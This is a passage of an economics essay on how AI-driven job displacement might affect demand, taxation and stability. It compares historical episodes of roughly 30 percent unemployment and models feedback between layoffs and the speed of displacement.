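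The form of redistribution also affects how easily a government can reverse it. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, taxes on wealth lower the Gini coefficient for wealth from about 0.63 to 0.15, while a basic income funded by income tax leaves it almost unchanged. People who receive the basic income have money to spend but own little, so they depend on the next government to keep paying. Shares in their own names would be harder to take away than a yearly payment, although a determined government could still take them.

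### An economy of owners

A thought experiment can test whether owners need everyone else as customers. Suppose machines do all the work and people without capital earn and buy nothing. Output is 100. The state takes 20 in tax and spends it. Owners consume a fifth of the remaining 80, as Imas assumes, and invest the rest. Owners then buy 16 for their own use and 64 for investment, and the state buys 20, so all the output is sold.

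Whether this can continue depends on what the investment produces. The economy's growth rate is

share of output invested × output per dollar of capital − rate at which capital wears out

In Fornaro and Wolf's example, $100 of machines produces about $24 a year in the tasks they do, and 15 percent of the machines wear out each year. The growth rate is 0.64 × 24 − 15, or about 0.4 percent. Most output replaces old machines, and the economy keeps running without any wage earners as customers. If machines were twice as productive, the economy would have to grow by about 16 percent a year to use all the investment.

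| | Owners' consumption | State purchases | Investment | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 of machines produces $24 a year | 16 | 20 | 64 | 0.4% |
| $100 of machines produces $48 a year | 16 | 20 | 64 | 16% |
| $48 a year, no growth, owners consume more | 49 | 20 | 31 | 0% |
| $48 a year, no growth, the state buys more | 8 | 61 | 31 | 0% |

Growth of 16 percent a year would double the economy in less than five years, so the economy would eventually run short of land, energy or materials. To keep production from falling, owners would then have to consume about 61 percent of their after-tax income, or the state would have to buy 61 percent of output. But a fall in production would not necessarily hurt the owners, who might already have all they want, like those on Imas's island.

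The state could support sales by giving people money, but it could also do so by buying weapons or spacecraft. Drago and Laine suggest that the wealthy might want to colonize Mars or excavate the oceans, and that much of the economy could "run in loops that avoid human consumers entirely." Owners who are short of customers therefore have a reason to want more spending, but not necessarily by the unemployed.

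Carvalho describes a more extreme version in which rich families stop using markets. A family that owns a car factory could convert it to make robots, which would grow the family's food and run its household. Today the family pays tax on its profits, its employees' wages and its purchases. If the robots supplied everything directly, there would be no sales or wages to tax. Owners could instead form a club and trade important resources only with one another. A government could still tax land or the machines, but only if it had power over their owners.

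Such an economy would also need owners to respect one another's property. Owners would no longer depend on workers, but they would depend on the people who commanded the machines. With no large public to satisfy, whoever controlled the police and army could take wealth from the other owners, much as the president's circle did in Equatorial Guinea.

Small owners could also fall behind without anyone taking their property. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* assumes, based on household data, that some families persistently earn higher returns than others, and that a family's return typically differs from the average by about 5 percentage points. If two families each started with $1 million, earned 3 and 8 percent a year, and reinvested all their returns, they would have about $2.4 million and $10.1 million after 30 years.

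People with only their work to sell would be outside this economy from the start. So would many people whose pension or house was too small to live on, owners of businesses that served wage earners, and most people in countries without AI companies. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of experts who expect people to remain in the economy, even if only "as capital holders and consumers." But at current levels of ownership, the poorer half of Americans would hold almost no capital.

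People left out of the automated economy could still work for one another, as people did before AI. They would have skills and unmet needs, and they could trade despite being poor. Their living standards would depend on whether they kept enough land, energy and tools to produce what they needed. If owners of capital bought up those resources for data centers and robot factories, even a separate economy might be impossible.

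## Countries near 30 percent unemployment, and whether that level is a threshold

A few countries have already had unemployment of about 25 percent or more. The United States and Germany reached that level in the early 1930s, and Spain and Greece did around 2013. South Africa has been at that level for about a decade. If economies broke down at a particular unemployment rate, these five should have broken down at similar rates.

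### What happened to output, spending and prices

The table shows the largest falls around each country's slump and the latest figures for South Africa. Output and consumption are adjusted for inflation, while tax revenue and prices are nominal. A dash means the estimates are too uncertain to compare.

| | United States | Germany | Spain | Greece | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak unemployment | About 25% (1933) | About 30% of employees (1932) | About 26% (2013) | About 27.5% (2013) | About 35% (late 2021) |
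| Time above 20% | 1932–35 | 1931–33 | 2011–15 | 2012–17 | Most years since 2000 |
| Output | −26% | −16% to −25% | −9% | About −25% | +0.4% in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Household consumption | −18% | — | More than −10% | More than −20% | +0.8% in the same quarter |
| Tax revenue | Federal receipts about −50% | National taxes about −25% | −28% (2007–09) | About −17% | Up from 25.1% to 25.9% of GDP in 2025/26 |
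| Share prices | −89% | About −65% | −63% | More than −90% | Record highs in 2025 |
| House prices | About −26% | — | −30% to −37% | About −42% | Rose more slowly than other prices |

Spain and Greece had almost the same unemployment rate in the same year, but Greek output fell nearly three times as far, so the unemployment rate alone would have been a poor guide to how much either economy had shrunk. Spain lost many jobs for each percentage point of output lost because its housing boom had employed many builders, often on temporary contracts that were cheap to end.

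Share prices fell further than anything else in the four slumps. The Dow Jones index of US shares dropped from 381 in September 1929 to 41 in July 1932 and did not regain its old peak until November 1954, according to Federal Reserve History's *Stock Market Crash of 1929*. Most of that fall came before unemployment peaked. Spanish shares also hit their lowest point in 2012, a year before Spanish unemployment peaked, but Greek shares reached theirs in February 2016, more than two years after Greek unemployment peaked. Investors were reacting to expected profits and the danger to banks, neither of which closely followed the unemployment rate.

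American house prices are harder to establish. Halbur (2011), in *Housing Prices Fall Lower; Worse Than Great Depression*, gives a fall of 25.9 percent. Econlib's *Home Prices During the Great Depression* cites an index by the economist Robert Shiller in which prices fell only about 7 percent between 1929 and 1933 after adjusting for inflation. The two figures are roughly compatible, because consumer prices fell by about a quarter in those years. Borrowers faced the full fall in dollar terms, since their mortgage debts did not shrink with prices. The recovery is more disputed. In a version of Shiller's index, prices in 1940 were within 5 percent of their 1930 level, but Fishback and Kollmann (2014), in *New Multicity Estimates of the Changes in Home Values, 1920-1940*, report that they were 18.7 to 35.6 percent below it in every alternative series.

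In 1932 the US Congress passed the largest tax increase in American history in percentage terms, but American Heritage's *Bad Medicine* notes that the budget still did not balance. The article also blames the increase for deepening the slump, although bank failures and a one-third fall in the money supply were probably more important.

### Five ways of counting the unemployed

These rates are less comparable than they look. The US government did not begin a monthly survey of the labor force until March 1940, so the famous 25 percent figure is a later reconstruction. At the time, the government's Committee on Economic Security considered the available data so incomplete that it had to work from estimates in its *Estimates of Unemployment in the United States*.

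The reconstruction probably understates the lost work in 1932 and overstates unemployment later in the decade. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Labor Market During the Great Depression and the Current Recession*, 56 percent of the 2.5 million workers covered by a March 1932 survey of employers were part-time, mostly because their firms had too little work. Only about a quarter of the firms replied, but many workers counted as employed were probably underemployed. From 1933, the standard estimates counted people in federal work programs as unemployed. Darby, in *Three-and-a-Half Million U.S. Employees Have Been Mislaid*, found that treating them as employed lowers unemployment between 1934 and 1941 by 2 to 3.5 million people, or roughly 4 to 7 percent of the labor force.

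In 1932 an average of 5.6 million Germans were registered as unemployed at labor offices. They were about 30 percent of employees but less than 20 percent of everyone who worked or wanted to, because millions of Germans were farmers, shopkeepers or relatives helping in a family business. The American unemployment rate counts the self-employed as part of the labor force. About 13 million Americans were out of work in 1933, when nonfarm employers had 23.7 million people on their payrolls, so the US rate would have been about 35 percent if calculated roughly the German way.

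The difference matters because people who call 30 percent a breaking point usually have Germany in mind. German democracy fell even though unemployment, measured as a share of the whole labor force, was lower there than in the United States, where democracy survived.

Spain, Greece and South Africa use household surveys similar to the American one. South Africa also publishes a broader rate that adds people who are available for work but not looking, and the few who are looking but not available. In the third quarter of 2026, the official rate was 33.7 percent and the broader rate was 44.0 percent, according to SAnews' *Unemployment marginally increases in third quarter* (2026). The counts in the same release imply that about 40 percent of working-age people had a job, compared with 59 percent of American adults.

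### What kept people spending

Consumption fell less than output in the United States, Spain avoided a fall as large as the American one, and South African households are still increasing their spending. Most of the support for spending came from people or institutions whose income did not depend on the lost jobs.

In Spain and Greece, unemployed people often relied on the income of a parent or grandparent. Most of the Greek unemployed received no unemployment benefit, and in surveys about half of Greek households named pensions as their main source of income. Young adults stayed in or returned to the family home, where one pension could support several people. This worked because the state kept paying pensions, though Greece cut them repeatedly.

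Greece could go on paying because its euro-area partners and the International Monetary Fund lent it about €290 billion between 2010 and 2018, more than a year and a half of Greek output. The lenders demanded spending cuts that deepened the slump, but without the loans Greece would have had to cut more, and suddenly. Spain borrowed about €41 billion to rescue its banks, and its government's borrowing costs fell after the European Central Bank promised in July 2012 to do whatever was needed to preserve the euro. Both countries also sold holidays and goods to foreigners who still had wages, and several hundred thousand people left each country to work elsewhere.

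Americans had much less to fall back on in 1933. There was no national unemployment insurance, few families had a second earner, and bank failures had wiped out many people's savings. Nonfarm employers cut 24.3 percent of their jobs between 1929 and 1933, and the Congressional Research Service links part of the loss of service jobs to laid-off workers who could no longer afford to spend as much at grocers and clothing stores. Germany had introduced unemployment insurance in 1927, but its government cut benefits and shortened their duration as the slump went on.

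South Africa relies on social grants, which about 26.5 million people receive, far more than the 16.8 million who have a job. Most grants go to children, pensioners and disabled people, and whole families live on them. Adults without work can get the Social Relief of Distress grant, which paid R370 a month to roughly eight million people in 2026, according to the Mail & Guardian. That is between 3 and 4 percent of the country's monthly output per person. At best, South Africa's grants keep the unemployed from destitution, and they are far too small to replace a wage. The distress grant costs about R36 billion a year, or 0.4 percent of GDP. In the earlier example of 30 percent unemployment, replacing 40 percent of lost wages would cost 6.2 percent of national income.

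Informal work helps less in South Africa than in many poorer countries. Formal employers account for 12.3 million of the country's 16.8 million jobs, and the other 4.5 million are in informal businesses, private households and other work outside the formal sector.

### How South Africa has lasted

South Africa is the only one of the five where unemployment this high has become normal. *Economy grows by 0.4% in third quarter* (SAnews, 2026) reported that the economy grew by 0.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026 and household consumption by 0.8 percent. Azar Jammine, chief economist at the consultancy Econometrix, told Xinhua that the country had gone five years without a recession (*South Africa's GDP edges up 0.4 pct in Q3 2026*, 2026).

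South Africa's public finances have even improved. In *Medium-Term Budget Policy Statement 2026*, finance minister Enoch Godongwana (2026) said that years of corruption, COVID-19, low growth and rising debt had taken the country to "the brink of a fiscal crisis", but that debt was now falling relative to GDP. Debt peaked at 74.6 percent of GDP in 2025/26, and the Treasury expects it to drop below 70 percent by 2032/33, according to allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026). Before interest payments, the government takes in more than it spends.

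South Africa's tax system survives because it hardly depends on the people who are out of work. About 1.07 million people with incomes above R750,000 a year, an eighth of income tax payers, pay 61.5 percent of personal income tax, according to figures in Daily Investor's *South Africa has 8.3 million personal income taxpayers*. Much of the rest of the government's income comes from tax on company profits. GroundUp's *10 key takeaways from the budget speech* (2026) reported that revenue in 2026 was about R54 billion higher than expected, largely because high gold and platinum prices increased company tax receipts.

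This is also the main reason to doubt that South Africa is a good precedent for AI. Most of its unemployed never had a well-paid job to lose, and many have never had a job. AI might instead displace high earners. If a quarter of the people with incomes above R750,000 lost all their taxable income, income tax revenue would fall by about 15 percent, even though that quarter makes up only about 1 percent of the labor force. The unemployment rate would rise from 33.7 percent to less than 35 percent, but the government's finances would be far worse.

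The country's stability has also come with serious harm, including the deadly unrest of 2021. Youth unemployment is 47.3 percent, and 3.7 million people are too discouraged to look for work. Employment rose by 101,000 in the third quarter, but unemployment also rose because the labor force grew by 198,000. Jammine thought investment was too low to keep up with population growth. The strain is clearest in local government. Customers owe municipalities R484.5 billion for services, R57 billion more than a year earlier, and in June the Treasury suspended transfers to 69 municipalities that were not paying their own creditors.

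### Why the comparison is limited

Falling output caused the unemployment in the four slumps, whereas firms that automate would cut staff while still able to produce as much. The falls in tax revenue and share prices in the table mostly reflect lost output and profit, and an automated economy might not lose either. But a household that has lost its wage is in the same position in both cases, so the evidence on how families cope applies better to automation than the evidence on stock markets.

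South Africa shows that very high unemployment can persist, but not what would happen if a rich country reached that level quickly. Most unemployed South Africans never had a mortgage, so the country's banks did not have to absorb losses on mortgages held by a third of the labor force.

Outside help might also be missing. Greece had lenders, tourists and places where its young people could find work because most people elsewhere in Europe still had jobs. If AI displaced workers in every rich country at once, fewer foreign customers would have wages to spend, and the unemployed would have no obvious place to emigrate. The countries that owned the AI would probably have money to lend, but they might have many unemployed people of their own to support.

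### What would count as a threshold

The five countries do not fit the pattern of a threshold, a level at which something changes in kind, such as banks failing together or a government losing control, at 30 percent unemployment. Germany's banking crisis came in July 1931, about seven months before unemployment peaked. Greece closed its banks for three weeks in 2015 because people feared that the country would leave the euro, and unemployment had by then been falling for over a year. South Africa has had higher unemployment than either country without a general banking crisis.

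Households have different breaking points, so the number in financial trouble can rise smoothly. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, March 2026) gives the example of a borrower whose income is 1.5 times her debt payments. Her chance of defaulting within a year is about 2 percent, but it rises to 18 percent if her income falls by 20 percent and to 40 percent if her income falls by 30 percent. The risk grows faster than the loss of income, which is a good reason to worry about deep pay cuts, but there is no point at which borrowers as a group suddenly default.

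A better candidate for a threshold is the strength of the feedback between layoffs. Suppose each lost job destroys a further fraction *f* of a job, because the person who lost it buys less. The jobs lost in the second round destroy *f* times as many again, and so on. The total is

initial loss × (1 + *f* + *f*² + ...) = initial loss / (1 − *f*)

| Initial job loss, in points of unemployment | Total at *f* = 0.3 | Total at *f* = 0.5 | Total at *f* = 0.8 |
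|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.1 | 10 | 25 |
| 10 | 14.3 | 20 | 50 |
| 15 | 21.4 | 30 | 75 |

At *f* = 1 the sum has no limit. Every round of layoffs is as large as the one before, so an initial loss of 15 points would eliminate every job by the seventh round. In practice the process would stop earlier, because pensioners, owners and the government would keep buying things. The multiplier of 1.5 used in earlier examples corresponds to an *f* of one-third, which turns an initial loss of 15 points into a total loss of 22.5.

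This table shows no threshold at 30 percent. Within each column, doubling the initial loss doubles the total. The outcome changes in kind as *f* approaches 1, which could happen at any unemployment rate.

### What determines the strength of the feedback

The value of *f* depends on how much spending a layoff removes and how many jobs that spending supported. Suppose that when sales fall by the equivalent of one worker's wage, 0.6 of a job disappears, with imports and profits absorbing the rest. Then

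*f* = 0.6 × MPC × (1 − share of pay that benefits replace)

where the MPC, as before, is the marginal propensity to consume. With the earlier values for households that still have savings (0.3) and households that have used them up (0.9), an initial loss of 15 points leads to these totals:

| Share of lost pay that benefits replace | While savings last | After savings run out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3 points (*f* = 0.18) | 32.6 points (*f* = 0.54) |
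| 40% | 16.8 points (*f* = 0.11) | 22.2 points (*f* = 0.32) |
| Two-thirds | 16.0 points (*f* = 0.06) | 18.3 points (*f* = 0.18) |

Without benefits, the same layoffs do several times as much additional damage after people's savings run out as before. How long people have been unemployed therefore matters at least as much as how many are unemployed. If benefits replace two-thirds of pay, *f* after savings run out is the same as it would have been at the start without benefits.

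The 0.6 is an assumption, and there is no reliable historical figure for it. Between 1929 and 1933, US employers cut 4.3 million jobs in mining, construction and manufacturing and 3.3 million in services, or about 0.76 service jobs for each job in the other group. This ratio can't be used as *f*, because failing banks and falling prices destroyed jobs in both groups directly.

A particular unemployment rate can be a threshold if *f* rises with unemployment. Suppose *f* is 0.3 until total job losses reach 20 points. Beyond that, banks get into trouble and stop lending to healthy firms, so each additional lost job causes 1.2 more job losses. After 30 points, the weak banks have all failed, and *f* returns to 0.3.

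In this economy, an initial loss of 14 points leads to a total loss of 20 points. An initial loss of 14.1 points leads to a total of 33, because once losses pass 20 points they keep causing further losses until the total passes 30. If enough new jobs then appeared to cut the initial loss from 14.1 to 13 points, the total would fall only to about 31, although the same initial loss would have led to a total of less than 19 if the banks had never failed. The initial loss would have to drop below 12 points before the economy returned to the lower level of unemployment.

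This threshold is real, and it comes from the banks. With more capital, they might not get into trouble until losses reached 30 points, or might avoid it altogether. Deposit insurance, which the United States introduced in response to the bank failures of the early 1930s, removes one of the main reasons for bank runs. To tell how close it was to such a threshold, a government would need to know not only the unemployment rate but also how much capital lenders had, how long savings would last, and when benefits were due to end.

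### A claim that displacement becomes explosive

In a March 2026 paper, Chen claims to find a different threshold, in the speed of AI progress. In the model, displaced workers spend less, and companies with weaker sales automate more to protect their margins, which leads to further layoffs. New tasks for people counteract this, and they keep up if AI improves slowly. Above a critical speed, according to the paper, the economy enters an "explosive" regime in which labor's share of income collapses.

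To test whether a system is explosive, economists nudge it slightly away from its resting point and calculate what happens to the gap. After *t* years, the gap is

initial gap × *e*^(*λt*)

If *λ* is positive, the gap keeps growing. If it is negative, the gap closes. The proof in the paper arrives at

*λ* = −(displacement effect − new-task effect + demand feedback)

The minus sign at the front of the formula contradicts the claim. Faster displacement and stronger feedback both make *λ* more negative, so under this formula the economy returns to its resting point sooner.

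The paper's own numbers give the same result. The displacement effect is 0.80 × 0.15, or 0.12, and the demand feedback is 0.30 × 0.85, or about 0.26. The new-task effect is only a few thousandths. That makes *λ* about −0.37, so a gap would halve in roughly two years. A separate formula puts the critical growth rate of AI capability at about 0.44 a year, above the 0.40 in the paper's "explosive" scenario.

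The argument would still fail without the minus sign. *λ* would then be about +0.37 in every scenario, because the feedback term is much larger than the new-task term. The economy would be explosive even when AI improved by 5 percent a year, a case the paper describes as gradual and manageable.

Even without an explosion, a steady push can lower the labor share a long way, so the simulations can still be informative. With AI capability growing by 20 percent a year and no policy response, simulated consumption falls by 5 to 12 percent over a decade, compared with 5 percent in the recession of 2007–09. Across 2,000 runs with varied assumptions, new tasks absorb the displacement in the typical run, but about 14 percent of runs end with demand more than 30 percent short. The strength of the feedback was set to match past declines in the labor share, so the runs are not evidence that such feedback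 exists. They also assume that owners spend only 15 cents of an extra dollar, less than most estimates, which makes the simulated outcomes worse.

In the November version, Meng and Chen drop the model and examine how much displacement current employment data can rule out. They neither repeat nor correct the claim of an explosive regime, so that claim has no sound proof.

### Why speed matters

The speed of displacement matters even without an explosion, because people need time to find other work. Suppose AI eventually displaces 30 percent of the labor force, either over three years in a fast case (10 points a year) or over twenty years in a slow case (1.5 points a year). Assume also that a fixed share of displaced workers who are still unemployed find lasting jobs each year. The table leaves out further job losses caused by reduced spending and people who would have been unemployed anyway.

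| Share of displaced people who find work each year | Peak if displacement takes 3 years | Peak if it takes 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24.4 points | 7.4 points |
| 5% | 28.5 points | 19.2 points |
| None | 30 points | 30 points |

If a fifth of displaced workers find jobs each year, slow displacement causes roughly the unemployment of an ordinary recession for two decades, rather than that of a depression. Slower displacement helps much less if AI also does most of the new work, because few displaced workers would then find jobs however gradually the losses came.

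Slower displacement does not reduce the total time workers spend unemployed. In the first row, a displaced worker waits five years on average in both cases, but fewer workers are waiting at the same time in the slow case. In the earlier fiscal example, each point of unemployment left a yearly gap of about 0.3 percent of national income after existing taxes on profit. Over the first ten years, these gaps would add up to about 39 percent of one year's national income in the fast case and about 14 percent in the slow case.

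### If displacement is fast

Rapid displacement of workers could look like good news for the first few months. Companies' wage bills drop while most of their customers are still spending, so profits and share prices rise. Laid-off workers have benefits and some savings. Prices may also be rising, as in Fornaro and Wolf's model, and that would make the central bank reluctant to cut interest rates. Income tax receipts fall almost at once, but rising share prices may make the problem look temporary.

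The trouble starts when the supports run out together. Because the layoffs happen within a short period, millions of people exhaust their benefits within the same few months. On the earlier figures, the feedback could triple as savings disappear. State governments cut staff at the same time, and homeowners who can no longer pay try to sell into a market with few buyers. Lenders then become cautious, and companies start to lose more in sales than they save on wages.

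Unrest could speed this up if it frightened investors, and voters could slow it down by forcing limits on automation. Falling wages and prices would also counteract the slump, as would interest rate cuts once inflation had eased.

The outcome depends mainly on whether help arrives in time. In the first version, Chen estimates that interest rate changes and existing benefits take effect within about six months, new transfer programs within one to three years, and retraining or a shorter working week within three to ten. In the fast case, unemployment peaks in the third year, so a program that Congress begins to design after the layoffs start may only just be in time, and retraining will be too late. If benefits continue automatically, most of the chain may never start. The government would borrow heavily for several years, and by the tenth year only about 5 of the 30 percentage points of displaced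 workers would still be out of work, if a fifth of the displaced found jobs each year.

### If displacement is slow

Slow displacement gives every institution time to adjust. If unemployment rises by 7 points, most displaced people can still rely on working relatives, banks can build up capital as defaults rise, and governments can shift taxes from wages to consumption and capital before wage tax revenue disappears. The economy also has time to grow, which makes each year's support easier to afford.

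Severe damage would be mostly local. According to Chen's first version, Detroit's house prices fell by 40 percent and foreclosures tripled when its car industry declined in the 2000s, and house prices in Houston fell by 30 percent after the oil bust of the 1980s. Many of the savings banks that had lent on Houston property failed. Neither collapse brought down the national economy by itself, because the rest of the country still had jobs. Cities with many software or finance workers could decline in the same way, one after another, while national house prices and share indexes kept rising.

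In the slow case, the risk is that governments are never forced to respond. No single year would be bad enough to trigger emergency legislation, and the official unemployment rate would understate the problem as people gave up looking for work. Owners' share of income would rise for two decades, giving them more influence over the laws that determine who gets support. If only 5 percent of the displaced found work each year, unemployment would rise by 19 points, but so gradually that each new generation of voters might see it as normal, as many South Africans have had to.

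Most people who live on capital could therefore go on getting richer if displacement is slow. If it is fast, they and the workers who lost their jobs face falling share prices, failing lenders and unpredictable politics within a few years.
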